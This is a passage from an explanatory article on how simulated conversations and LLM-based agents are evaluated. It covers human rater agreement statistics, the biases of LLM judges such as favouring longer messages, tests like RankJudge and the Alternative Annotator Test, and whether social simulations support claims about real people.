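After two simulated days, the researchers interviewed the agents to test their memory ("Who is running for mayor?") and to ask about their plans and their reactions to events such as a burning breakfast.

The 100 raters each watched a replay of one agent's life and could look through its memory. They then read five sets of answers to the same questions and ranked them from most to least believable. Four sets came from versions of the agent with all, some or none of its memories. The fifth came from a crowd worker (someone who does small paid tasks online) who had watched the same replay and answered in the agent's voice. The researchers turned the rankings into TrueSkill ratings, which extend Elo ratings to contests with more than two players.

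| Who answered | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Agent with full memory | 29.89 |
| Agent without reflections | 26.88 |
| Agent without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowd worker | 22.95 |
| Agent without any of these memories | 21.21 |

With TrueSkill's default settings, these ratings imply that a rater would rank the full agent above the crowd worker about 88% of the time. The ratings of the crowd workers and the agent without memories did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

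The ranking is good evidence that memory helps, but weak evidence that the agents were more believable than people. The workers were speaking for a fictional character they had just met. The researchers checked only one answer from each worker and had four of the 25 sets rewritten. The paper presents the human answers as a basic level of competence, not the best that people can do.

The raters scored interview answers of a few sentences, never conversations, so they had little chance to notice some of the agents' habits. The researchers observed that the agents' dialogue was too formal and cooperative. One agent greeted her husband formally and told him at the end that it had been good talking to him. Another, who was planning a party, hardly ever refused a suggestion, even when it had nothing to do with her interests.

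The researchers assigned agents and questions at random, so two raters seldom read the same answers, and the study provides little evidence of how much raters agree. Later studies more often have several people read the same whole conversation, sometimes next to a real one, and report how much the raters agree.

### Five ways to ask which speaker is more human

How researchers collect ratings can change the result as much as who gives them. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tested five ways of collecting ratings on the same chatbots. In each chat, a crowd worker and a chatbot both took six turns. They compared BlenderBot 3B, which they expected to win, with three alternatives: the same model without a minimum reply length, a much smaller model, and a model of the same size that was not trained on dialogue. The table shows how often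 raters found BlenderBot 3B more human.

| How raters judged | Against shorter replies | Against smaller model | Against model without dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting, picking one of two replies each turn | 79% | 54% | 93% |
| Reading two chats between a person and a model | 77% | 61% | 54% |
| Reading two chats that models held with themselves | 83% | 55% | 61% |
| Chatting with one model, judging each reply | 52% | 52% | 62% |
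| Chatting with one model, scoring it from 1 to 5 at the end | 59% | 66% | 73% |

No method was best at separating all three pairs. The last column has the widest spread, from 93% to 54% for the same two models. Smith and colleagues suggest that when a reply ignores the previous message, this is obvious to the person who wrote that message but easier to miss for someone reading two finished chats.

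Part of the 93% comes from counting wins by chat. In the two methods with a judgment at every turn, a model won a chat by winning most of its turns. BlenderBot 3B won 84% of single turns in this comparison. Against shorter replies, it won 68% of single turns and 79% of chats. If turns were independent, a model that wins 68% of them would win at least three out of five about 81% of the time, so counting by chat makes a moderate lead look large.

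Smith and colleagues regard a method as more sensitive when it gives the expected winner a higher win rate. But a sensitive method can respond to the wrong thing, such as reply length. Raters who compared two models side by side found the one with longer replies more human about 80% of the time, although the models differed only in minimum reply length. Raters who saw one model at a time hardly noticed the difference. The extra length may have helped those chatbots, whose replies could otherwise be very short. But in SOTOPIA, GPT-4 already used almost three times as many words per turn as people did, so a side-by-side test that rewards length would favour GPT-4 over a person.

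The final scores depended more on the last few replies than on the first few, which suggests that raters remembered the end of a chat best. Single-model scores also varied by collection day, so the researchers tested all four models at the same time. A Likert score from one study is therefore a poor benchmark for another study with different raters. The chatbots are out of date, but these effects come from the raters and probably still apply.

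### A scene in which the model got worse

Ratings and choices can conflict even when the same people give both. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) used a negotiation scene from a company that makes communication training software. The script gives the learner choices at each step, and the study followed the path that counts as best practice. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 90 other scenarios, wrote an alternative to each of 23 scripted replies.

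Each of the 38 raters judged about half of the scene, so every reply had 19 raters. They first picked which of two replies fitted the conversation better. Afterwards they rated the same replies on six qualities, including naturalness (1 to 3) and overall quality (1 to 5).

Ratings of the scripted replies rose as the scene went on, while those of the model's replies fell. For overall quality, the model's rating fell relative to that of the scripted replies by 0.029 points per turn, or about 0.64 points from the first turn to the last. Averaged over the scene, the two sets of replies did not differ significantly on five of the six qualities. On the sixth, use of background knowledge, the model started ahead but gradually lost its lead.

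Raters favoured the script much more clearly when choosing between replies than when rating them. A majority chose the model's reply in only three of the 23 turns. The average ratings may look closer because the scale is short, so a rater can give two replies the top mark for naturalness and still prefer one.

The raters' choices did not show the decline, though. The model's share of the votes had no significant trend over the scene, but it swung from 1 of 19 at turn 12 to 13 of 19 at turn 19. Raters compared only one pair of replies at each turn, so a single good or bad line could hide a slow change. The evidence that the model got worse therefore comes only from human ratings of a single scene. Lu and colleagues tested three more scenes, but with an LLM judge instead of people.

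The script's writer also knew how the negotiation would end and could build up to it, which people in ordinary conversation can't do. The script's rising scores may therefore reflect good plotting. Human-written text was rated above a model's here but below a model's in *Generative Agents*, probably in part because the human text was a professional's script in this study and a crowd worker's improvised answers in the other.

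The researchers also showed five exchanges to two of the company's instructional designers. The designers cared whether a reply's tone suited the emotions of the scene, whether it nudged the learner towards the lesson, and whether it was short and made its point early. The rating form had no direct questions about these. Most crowd workers in the chatbot study, by contrast, preferred longer replies.

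### Who rates, and what they are shown

Smith and colleagues cite earlier work showing that specialists tend to agree with one another more than crowd workers do, even when both groups pick the same winner. Researchers can get some of this consistency by screening crowd workers. For SOTOPIA, Zhou and colleagues accepted 43 of 235 applicants, rejecting those whose scores correlated poorly with the researchers' own. The instructions included examples of good and bad scoring, and specified that a pizza and a dessert should earn only one point for financial and material benefits.

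Screening removes careless workers, but it can also remove careful ones who see things differently. High agreement after screening partly shows that the raters learned the researchers' view of what counts.

A tie option, such as "cannot tell", changes what the percentage of correct votes means. Suppose 40% of raters can recognise a simulated conversation and the other 60% cannot. If everyone must choose, about 70% will be right, because about half of the 60% will guess correctly. If that 60% all answer "cannot tell" instead, 40% will be right and nobody will be wrong, which describes the group better. In practice, some people choose that answer at the slightest doubt and others avoid it, so researchers need to report ties separately. ThreadBench added ties to the votes for the simulated thread, which made its percentages hard to interpret.

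Showing raters a real conversation gives them a point of comparison, but they may prefer the simulated one. *MPCEval* gives an example from a group solving a problem by chat. The real next message was "@all where you gone", from someone who had lost track of the discussion, while the model's message continued with the task. Most readers would probably say the model's message is better, but they might well choose the real one if asked which a person wrote. Raters asked that second question can still miss faults. In the ThreadBench test, many of the 436 people overlooked the long, similar comments in simulated threads.

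### Agreement figures that cannot be ranked

Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *T1-BENCH*, had six people with graduate degrees in science or engineering score 60 simulated customer-service conversations for coherence and helpfulness. The conversations ranged from requests about one service, such as a flight, to requests that combined four. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

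alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement between two scores on a numbered scale is usually measured as the square of their difference, so scores of 1 and 5 count as 16 times as much disagreement as scores of 1 and 2. Alpha was 0.687 for coherence and 0.657 for helpfulness, so the raters disagreed about a third as much as they would have by chance. Winata and colleagues call this acceptable. By a stricter convention, alpha must be at least 0.667 to support even tentative conclusions, and only the coherence scores meet that threshold.

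Alpha depends heavily on how much the conversations differ in quality. Suppose two raters give three conversations the scores 5 and 4, 2 and 2, and 4 and 5. Their average squared disagreement is 0.67, the disagreement expected by chance is 3.73, and alpha is 0.82. If the second conversation were better and both raters gave it a 4, they would disagree as much as before, but the scores would be closer together. The disagreement expected by chance would then be only 0.53, and alpha would fall to −0.25. A benchmark of uniformly fluent conversations can therefore have low alpha even if its raters are as careful as those on other benchmarks.

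The table collects figures for human agreement from the studies discussed so far.

| Study | What people rated | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Seven SOTOPIA scores, grouped into five bands | Randolph's kappa | 0.50 |
| *SOTOPIA-π* | Believability | Randolph's kappa | 0.58 |
| *SOTOPIA-π* | Relationship | Randolph's kappa | 0.73 |
| Kamoi and colleagues, earlier version | Ten behaviours, turn by turn | Cohen's kappa | 0.17 |
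| Kamoi and colleagues | Interruptions | Correlation with the other raters' average | 0.73 |
| Kamoi and colleagues | Misunderstandings | Correlation with the other raters' average | 0.00 |
| Winata and colleagues | Coherence | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.69 |
| Winata and colleagues | Helpfulness | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.66 |

These agreement figures can't be ranked against each other because they come from different statistics. Randolph's kappa bases chance agreement on the number of possible answers, so it can be far higher than Cohen's kappa on the same data when most ratings fall in one category. Correlation ignores constant differences between raters, while alpha counts them as disagreement.

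Even two values of the same coefficient may not be comparable, because kappa depends on the number of rating categories. SOTOPIA's raters used 11-point scales, and the researchers grouped the scores into bands before calculating kappa. Overall kappa is 0.60 with three bands and 0.50 with five, and kappa for believability alone falls from 0.45 to 0.20. In SOTOPIA-π, two raters agreed on 79% of believability scores and 82% of relationship scores, yet the kappas are 0.58 and 0.73. The gap is so wide because the believability kappa matches a calculation with two categories, while the relationship kappa matches a calculation with three. With three categories, believability would have a kappa of about 0.69 at the same rate of agreement.

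Some studies report the reliability of the raters' average score instead of the agreement between individual raters. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), which had people rate 70 dialogues without knowing their source, uses one such coefficient, ICC(3,k), where k is the number of raters. This coefficient rises with the number of raters, even when agreement between individuals stays the same. For example, if the reliability of one rater's scores is 0.40, the average of five similar raters has a reliability of about 0.77.

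### Careless raters or different tastes

Low agreement can mean that raters were guessing or that they had different standards. Having the same people score some conversations again a week later would help show which. A rater who gives a conversation 8 and then 4 is probably unsure or inattentive. If one rater gives it 4 both times and another gives it 8 both times, they have different standards.

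Adding raters reduces the error from guessing, because random errors cancel out in the average, but it doesn't resolve differences in taste. If half of the raters love a conversation and half dislike it, the average is a middling score that nobody gave. In the negotiation scene, the 1–18 vote at turn 12 shows clear agreement. The 13–6 vote at turn 19 is harder to interpret, because 19 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in six.

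Raters' written reasons can show why they disagree. Smith and colleagues asked crowd workers to explain each choice between two replies. Workers who picked the longer reply often used words such as "detailed", while those who picked the shorter one used words such as "simple" and "direct". They also wrote shorter explanations, averaging 7.7 words against 8.9 for those who picked the longer reply. This looks like a difference of taste, with no correct answer that training could teach.

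Other disagreements are over questions that have a right answer, at least in principle. A speaker in a meeting either misunderstood a colleague or did not, although Kamoi and colleagues' annotators showed almost no agreement on this. Clearer definitions, the original audio or more context might improve agreement. Coherence probably lies in between, because most people will recognise a flat contradiction but differ on how much an abrupt change of subject matters.

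Averaging human ratings hides disagreement among the raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when people disagree, comparing an LLM judge with their pooled score often makes the judge seem as good as a human rater or better. That study covered summaries of code and descriptions of code changes, but the same could happen with conversations. If half of the readers find a blunt simulated customer realistic and the other half find it absurd, a judge that gives 5 out of 10 can match the average score without agreeing with any reader.

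## Can a language model replace the human rater?

Human raters are slow and expensive, and they often disagree, so many studies of simulated conversation use an LLM judge instead. Results so far have been mixed. In SOTOPIA, GPT-4's scores agreed with human ratings more closely on goals than on secrets. In CoCoEval, o4-mini labeled intent as unclear too often. In a study at Orange, GPT-4o-mini ranked simulated customers in the opposite order from the volunteers.

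*Simple Agents, Biased Judges* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on casual group chat, which is hard to judge because the participants have no goals whose completion can be checked and the score depends on a reader's impression.

### One model, three speakers

A simple loop called MPOD (Multi-Party Open Domain) generated the chats. A single model writes one message at a time for all three speakers, starting from a topic, three personas and an opening line.

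At each turn, a language model reads the last five messages and chooses who speaks next. The program then adds that speaker's persona to the instructions, and the model writes a message of up to 20 words, with fillers, pauses and slang where they fit. Because the model has only those five messages and that one persona, the method is closer to running separate agents than to writing a script.

The program then compares the new message with the same speaker's recent ones. If they are too similar in meaning, the model tries again with more randomness, up to five times. This is meant to stop the speakers from endlessly agreeing with one another. The chat ends after 12 turns.

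In a small test against ConvoGen, a system that gives each agent its own memory, human raters preferred the MPOD chat in 13 of 16 comparisons. The main experiment used MPOD alone, so that any difference between two chats would come from the models that wrote them.

### Eight people and three judges

Six models each wrote one chat on each of ten topics, ranging from plant-based diets to planning a heist. With 15 pairs of models, that gives 150 pairs of chats. Samanta and colleagues report 150 comparisons in some places and 319 in others. The 319 probably counts individual human judgments, about two for each pair of chats.

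Eight graduate students read the two chats side by side without knowing which models had written them. They picked the more natural chat, the more engaging one and the one they preferred overall, and could declare a tie on any of the three.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B acted as LLM judges on the same task. Their prompt included instructions to give brief reasons before the verdict, avoid length bias and consider a tie when the chats were close. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. A model won the pair if the judge picked it in both orders, or if it won the majority of three runs.

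| Overall preference | Same answer | Cohen's kappa | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | no figure | 0.29 | 21% |
| A person and Llama 3.3 | 46.0% | 0.11 | 0.2% (judge) |
| A person and GPT-5.2 | 47.3% | 0.14 | 0% (judge) |
| A person and Gemini 3 Flash | 49.3% | 0.18 | 0% (judge) |
| Two LLM judges | no figure | 0.68 | |

Samanta and colleagues conclude that the judges agree closely with one another but agree with people only at a near-random level. The finding that the judges agree with one another is solid, but the conclusion about their agreement with people needs some qualification.

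### Better than chance, but not by much

The paper compares the judges' 46% to 49% agreement with the 50% expected from a coin toss, but picking a chat at random would match a person only 39% to 40% of the time. The raters could also declare a tie, and people did so in 21% of cases. A judge that never declares a tie must disagree with them in all of those cases, so it can't agree more than 79% of the time, and a random pick would match a person in about half of the remaining cases.

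The published kappas imply almost the same baseline. Gemini's observed agreement of 0.493 and reported kappa of 0.18 give a chance agreement of about 0.385, since (0.493 − 0.385) / (1 − 0.385) ≈ 0.18. The judges therefore agreed with people 7 to 11 percentage points more often than chance would predict. When a person picked a winner, the judge picked the same one about 58% to 62% of the time.

People also agreed with one another less than the comparison suggests. A kappa of 0.29 with 21% ties means two people gave the same answer about 54% of the time, only 5 to 8 points more often than a person and a judge did. With 150 pairs of chats, each percentage is uncertain by about eight points either way, so the gap between people and the best judge could be due to chance.

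Human agreement, with a kappa of 0.29, is too low to entirely rule out ambiguity in the task as the cause of the judges' poor results, although the paper argues otherwise. Many of these pairs were probably close enough that a judge and a person could reasonably differ, just as two people did.

The rule for combining runs may also have hidden some ties. If a judge picked a different chat when the order changed, it had no stable preference, and the researchers could have recorded a tie. Instead, they used a third run to decide the winner. But the judges almost never declared a tie in any single run, although their prompt suggested it.

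### What the judges rewarded

The win rates are stronger evidence that the judges differ from people. Each model took part in 50 comparisons.

| Share of comparisons won | People | Llama 3.3 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 86% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 40% | 84% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 66% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46% | 52% | 12% | 42% |
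| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 38% | 36% | 28% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 18% | 18% | 14% | 20% |

The human column looks lower partly because a tie counts as a win for neither model. Each judge's column adds up to 300 points and the human column to only 234, so people declared a tie in 22% of pairs. If GPT-5.1 had an average share of ties, it lost about a third of its comparisons. People therefore chose it somewhat more often than they chose its opponents, but far less than 86% to 100% of the time.

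Human raters barely distinguished among the top four models, whose win rates were within two points of each other. The model judges found large differences among these four but disagreed on what they were. Gemini 3 Flash gave GPT-OSS a win rate of 12%, while Llama gave it 52%. Human raters and two of the judges ranked Qwen's chats last, and Gemini 3 Flash ranked them second to last.

Length seems to explain a good deal of this. GPT-5.1 wrote the longest messages, averaging 31 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Qwen wrote the shortest, at 18. The Llama judge ranked the six models in exact order of message length. For the three judges, length accounts for 51% to 94% of the variation in win rates, but these figures are unstable with only six models and don't separate length from other habits that come with it, such as formality.

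Like language models, most of the crowd workers who compared chatbot replies for Smith and colleagues preferred the longer ones. In the group chats, though, people did not clearly favor the longest messages, while the language-model judges still favored them even when told to ignore length.

The judges' preference for their own model family is less consistent. GPT-5.2 gave GPT-5.1 a perfect record, but the other two judges also ranked GPT-5.1 first, so this preference can explain only a small part of the result. Gemini 3 Flash gave Gemini 3 Pro 84%, well above the other judges' 40% and 70%. Llama gave its own chats 38%, close to the human figure. A check for own-family preference alone would have missed the larger bias, which all three judges shared.

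### One guest speaker and a shuffled chat

A judge might prefer GPT-5.1's chats because they really are better. To check this, the researchers replaced one of three Llama 3.3 speakers with GPT-5.1 and kept the topics and personas the same. They expected that mixing two styles would make a chat less consistent, so a judge that rewarded consistency should rate it lower.

On all ten topics, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both preferred the mixed chat to the all-Llama chat and an all-GPT-5.1 chat to the mixed one, so chats with more GPT-5.1 text did better.

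| Human judgments | Mixed chat preferred | Unmixed chat preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against three Llama speakers | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Against three GPT-5.1 speakers | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Ten topics are enough to show that these judges have a preference. A judge choosing at random would produce a 10–0 result in a given direction about once in a thousand tries. But ten topics are little evidence about other kinds of conversation, and 45 human judgments are too few to exclude a modest human preference for GPT-5.1. The judges' ranking of the chats would also make sense if a GPT-5.1 speaker improved a conversation. However, the judges were unanimous where people were split, which counts against them.

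In the other test, the researchers shuffled the messages in GPT-5.1's chats, so that answers could come before questions. They paired each shuffled chat with an intact one by Qwen on the same topic. Both judges preferred the shuffled chat 10 times out of 10.

Samanta and colleagues conclude too much from this result when they say that the judges don't robustly penalise broken structure. People and GPT-5.2 ranked Qwen last of the six models, and Gemini 3 Flash ranked it second to last. The judges may have penalised the shuffled GPT-5.1 chats and still preferred them to Qwen's. The paper gives no human verdicts on these pairs, so we don't know how many people would have made the same choice. Comparing each GPT-5.1 chat with its own shuffled version would have isolated the effect of order.

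All the chats in the study were simulated, as the researchers say they found no suitable recordings of open, unscripted group chat. The experiment shows that model judges and people choose differently among simulated chats, but it doesn't test whether a judge would prefer a simulated chat to a real one. The simulated messages were also unusually short, with a 20-word limit, so the judges' preference for length might matter less, or more, in longer conversations.

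### Where judges do follow people

Other studies report much better agreement. The judge in SocialRL correlated at 0.93 with human ratings of goal completion, while o4-mini reached 0.55 and 0.59 on CoCoEval's general scores. *MultiTalk* (2026), which introduces the speech-model benchmark MultiTalkBench, reports one of the best results for group conversation.

In MultiTalkBench, a model takes the place of one named participant in a recording of a real conversation, usually a meeting, in English or Chinese. The recordings last 32.6 minutes on average. A program inserts the model's contributions into the transcript, and Gemma-4-31B scores them. Gemma first classifies the participant into one of four roles, such as a facilitator who runs the agenda or an evaluator who raises risks. It then scores the model on general qualities such as relevance, on group skills such as remembering who said what,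 and on how well it performs the duties of the role.

The researchers compared the judge's scores with human scores on 100 samples, 20 from each of five speech models. They did the same with a second judge, Qwen3.5-27B.

| Spearman correlation with human scores | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| General qualities | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Group skills | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Role | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Final score | 0.90 | 0.85 |

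These figures don't contradict the group-chat study, because the two tasks differ in at least three ways.

Raters judge different qualities. Whether a speaker answered a colleague's question depends mostly on the transcript, but which group of strangers a rater would rather keep chatting with depends a good deal on the rater.

The criteria also differ in how concrete they are. The MultiTalkBench rubric bases its scores on behavior a judge can look for, such as whether a speaker credits a statement to the right person and points out contradictory instructions instead of quietly following one of them. The judge may use only the target speaker's own lines as evidence. The group-chat prompt defined each quality in one sentence, for example as which chat sounds more like everyday talk.

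Finally, the systems in MultiTalkBench were easier to tell apart. On a scale from 0 to 100, the five models' final scores range from 2.5 to 13.2, compared with 68.7 for the people they replaced. In Chinese, two models averaged below 0.5 and two others averaged above 16, so a judge can reach a high correlation by recognising which responses are useless.

Like Krippendorff's alpha, a correlation falls when the conversations are close in quality, even if the judge's errors are no larger. The choice of statistic also matters. Ranking the six group-chat models by win rate gives a Spearman correlation with the human ranking of about 0.74 for the GPT-5.2 judge, 0.50 for Llama and 0.15 for Gemini 3 Flash. But GPT-5.2's kappa on individual pairs is only 0.14, and it gave one model a perfect record. Most of its correlation comes from placing Llama and Qwen last, as people did. With only six models,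 these correlations are very uncertain.

No study has varied these three things separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes. A rubric like MultiTalkBench's might raise agreement on casual chat, or it might only shift the disagreement to which criteria belong in the rubric.

### Judges that agree with each other

Some researchers use agreement among LLM judges as evidence that the judges are right. For example, the January 2026 version of *Sentipolis*, the simulation of 25 agents with emotions, used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to score the agents on six qualities, including empathy and believability. Under the heading "LLM as Judge Validation", it reported an average rank correlation of 0.895 between pairs of judges.

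The three judges agree, so the scores don't depend much on which one a researcher picks. People might still give different scores, because the judges could share the same errors.

In the group-chat study, the language-model judges agreed with one another much more than with people. Their kappa with one another was 0.68, which for judges that never declare a tie means the same verdict about 84% of the time, but no judge's kappa with people was above 0.18. Taking a majority vote among such judges would not help much, because voting only cancels errors that judges make independently.

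The Sentipolis judges could share a bias in the same way. If the emotion module made agents write longer or more expressive messages, and all three judges scored such messages higher, the module would appear to improve the agents even if human readers saw no improvement. The paper acknowledges in its limitations that a human baseline would help, and for now relies on the finding that GPT-4 could stand in for human raters in SOTOPIA. But that finding concerned a different judge and shorter conversations, and GPT-4's believability scores had a correlation of only 0.45 with those of human raters.

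A high average correlation can also hide disagreement about the main result. The study tested whether agents with emotions do better than agents without them. For agents running on GPT-4o-mini, adding emotions raised Claude's scores for emotional appropriateness by 13% and DeepSeek's by 25%, but lowered GPT-5.1's by 4%. For emotional continuity in agents running on Grok, the changes were +30%, +10% and −6%. The study published each judge's scores separately. An average of the three would have shown a gain in both cases.

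Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, because two judges who give opposite answers can't both be right, while two who agree may both be right or both be wrong.

### Testing a judge with planted faults

Researchers can test a judge without collecting human ratings by giving it conversations with known faults. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for conversations between a user and an AI assistant. Each item has two conversations about the same source document, one of which contains a single flaw planted in one turn. For example, the assistant might contradict itself, invent an answer or forget an instruction the user gave earlier.

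The judge must identify the better conversation, the turn that contains the flaw and the flaw's type, out of seven. It gets credit only if all three answers are right. In a five-turn conversation, random guessing would succeed about once in 70 attempts (2 × 5 × 7), compared with half the time if the judge only had to pick the better conversation.

GPT-5.5 wrote the good and flawed conversations separately, because if one were an edited copy of the other, a judge could find the flaw just by looking for the difference. Both assistants face the same kind of pressure. If the flaw is an invented answer, for example, both users ask something the document doesn't cover, and only one assistant admits this. GPT-5.5 then checked each pair and discarded those in which the flaw was missing, in the wrong turn or not the only one.

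When the researchers read 120 of the pairs themselves, they found 17 that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. These were concentrated among the hardest pairs, so the researchers removed the hardest 5% from the final set of 652.

Tang and colleagues ranked 21 judges with Elo ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959 and gpt-oss-20b last with 762, so the choice of judge matters a great deal. Judges easily caught invented answers and needless refusals, but had trouble with answers that obscured the main point with poorly organized but correct facts. The weakest judges labeled a large share of all flaws "evasion". Judges did better when they could check a flaw against the source than when it lay in the order of the material, which fits the difference between the group-chat study and MultiTalkBench.

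Two judges in the test also ranked higher when their own model had written the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 dropped from second place to seventh as a judge, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges kept nearly the same order. The researchers call this self-preference, but the same model wrote both conversations in every pair, so a judge could not gain by favouring its own text. More likely, each judge recognised flaws more easily when its own model had planted them. Developers can avoid this problem by using different models to write the test and to take it.

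RankJudge covers assistants that answer questions from documents, so a judge that does well on it may still misjudge a conversation among friends planning a trip. Researchers could build a similar test for simulated conversation by swapping two speakers' names halfway through, shuffling the turns, or making a character contradict an earlier statement. They could also pad every message with ten empty words, which a good judge should not reward, and have the judge compare a chat with itself, which should produce a tie.

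### Testing a judge against human raters

Planting faults in conversations can show whether a judge detects contradictions, but not whether its ratings of naturalness match people's. Testing that requires human ratings of the same kind of conversation that the judge will score. Researchers also need a standard for how much agreement is enough, because a correlation of 0.6 may be poor on one task and as good as any person could achieve on another.

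*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares an LLM judge with individual human raters. The test needs at least three raters and about 50 to 100 items that they have rated. It leaves out one rater at a time and measures whether the LLM judge or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters.

Suppose Ana and Ben prefer conversation A, Carla prefers B, and the judge picks A. With Carla left out, the judge agrees with both remaining raters and Carla agrees with neither, so the judge wins this item. With Ana left out, the judge and Ana each agree with Ben but not with Carla, so they draw, which counts in favour of both.

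The test compares how often the judge did at least as well as Carla with how often Carla did at least as well as the judge. Suppose these shares are 80% and 85% of the items. Because the judge is much cheaper than Carla, the researchers subtract a margin, chosen in advance, from her share. With a margin of 10 points, the comparison becomes 80% against 75%, and a statistical test checks whether the judge's lead could be due to chance. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people in this way.

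Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four kinds of prompt on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of the datasets. This count is generous, since any of 24 combinations could pass on each dataset. The models are also old by now.

Since the test requires the same people to rate many of the same items, it doesn't suit crowdsourced studies in which each worker rates a few conversations. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. Every item still needs at least three human ratings, but they can come from anyone. The procedure has four steps:

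1. Draw a random sample of the items, and three human ratings for each.
2. Calculate how well the three ratings agree, using Krippendorff's alpha.
3. Replace one of the three ratings with the judge's and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat many times, and pass the judge if alpha reliably falls by no more than a set margin.

By default, the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha), so it is small when raters agree closely. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations, or 35%. With the best prompt for each judge, they passed in 47%. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

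The group-chat judges would probably have failed this test. The human kappa there was 0.29, so agreement could fall by about 0.07, to 0.22, and still pass. Replacing one of three people leaves one pair of humans and two pairs of a human and a judge. Averaging the published kappas over those pairs gives 0.17 for Llama, 0.19 for GPT-5.2 and 0.21 for Gemini 3 Flash. This is only an approximation, because an average of kappas is not the same as alpha, and Gemini 3 Flash is close to the limit. The researchers could not have run the real test on their data, because they had only about two human judgments per pair of chats.

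The test means less when human raters barely agree, because a judge that guesses may do as well as a typical rater. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement on casual chat is 0.29, not far above that threshold. Kamoi and colleagues' annotators had close to zero agreement when naming misunderstandings in a meeting, which would fall below the threshold, so no judge can be shown to replace people at that task.

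Both tests pool all the conversations, so a judge can pass them and still favour one model's style. A judge whose scores correlate highly with human ratings can have the same bias. Researchers who want to rank systems therefore need to compare the judge with people separately for each system.

These checks apply only to the exact judge that researchers tested. In RankJudge, Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than both the smaller Sonnet 4.6 and the older Opus 4.6, and four rewritten prompts failed to close the gap. A newer version of an approved judge may therefore be worse, so a benchmark that changes its judge needs a new round of human ratings.

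## When does a simulation support a claim about real people?

An LLM judge that agrees closely with human raters can show that simulated conversations read like real ones. Many researchers also want to use simulations to predict what people would do in a situation that has not happened yet. Such predictions need different evidence because, as Li and Tao warned, an agent can write a convincing transcript without deciding as a person would.

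### A forum with a new rule

Suppose 20% of the comments on a hobby forum are hostile, and the owner is thinking of hiding hostile comments from everyone except their authors. A researcher builds a simulated forum and adjusts the agents' prompts until 20% of its comments are hostile too. Readers can't tell the simulated threads from the real ones. The researcher then applies the owner's rule in the simulation to see how many hostile comments the agents write.

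The effect of hiding hostile comments depends on why the agents are hostile. In one possible simulator, a fifth of the agents have rude personas and are hostile whatever they reply to. Hiding their comments doesn't change what they write, so the share of hostile comments stays at 20%.

In another simulator, nobody has a rude persona, but the agents retaliate. An agent answering a polite comment is hostile 10% of the time, and an agent answering a hostile one is hostile 60% of the time. If every comment answers the one before it, the hostile share h settles where

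h = 0.1 × (1 − h) + 0.6 × h

which gives h = 0.2. Under the new rule, agents see only polite comments, and the share falls to 10%.

Both simulators match the forum's tone perfectly before the rule. Afterwards, one predicts no change in hostility and the other predicts half as much. The researcher could also check whether hostile comments follow one another as often as on the real forum, but rude agents who seek each other out would produce the same pattern. Real users might respond in ways that neither simulator allows for, such as disguising their insults or leaving because nobody answers them.

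ThreadPDG came closest to real Reddit threads in ThreadBench, but it would be especially unsuitable here because its threads would keep their copied reply structure even if the rule changed who answers whom. Similarly, in tests of AI assistants, simulated customers who sounded more human did not always bring an assistant's success rate closer to its rate with real people.

### What researchers usually check

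*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, April 2025) reviews 35 papers in which language-model agents interact to simulate human social behaviour, including *Generative Agents*, SOTOPIA and OASIS. Of these, 22 relied mainly on subjective validation, which the review describes as a check of "believability", and 15 of those 22 used no other validation.

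Besides readers' impressions of a conversation, their category includes papers whose authors argued that a simulation resembled a well-known social pattern, such as an echo chamber, where people mostly meet opinions like their own. One person classified all the papers, so a second reader might have reached a slightly different count.

About half of the papers compared their simulations with human data or another objective standard. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), the journal version of the review, explains why this often doesn't help. The reviewers judge a simulation by whether its output is accurate enough for its purpose, which simulation researchers call operational validity. Someone who simulates a social platform usually wants to know what a different algorithm would do, yet many papers check the style of the posts. Unless the algorithm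 responds to style, the researchers need to check what users share, whom they follow and how they react to what they see.

For the forum, useful data would include how often people write again after a moderator removes their comment and what they write then. The researcher could have matched the forum's tone without checking either.

Comparing a simulation with well-known patterns has another weakness because the model may have learned those patterns in training. For example, language models are trained on many studies of echo chambers, so agents may form one because the model learned that online groups do so. Larooij and Törnberg call this data leakage. It would make a simulation look most accurate on the phenomena researchers already understand.

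### The right pattern for the wrong reason

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) offers a scale for what a simulation can explain. It defines a mechanism as the set of parts and activities that produces a phenomenon. A slide rule can multiply numbers correctly, but few people multiply that way, so it reproduces the answers without explaining how people reach them.

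| Level | What the researchers provide | In the forum example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation with no defined target | Agents post and reply freely |
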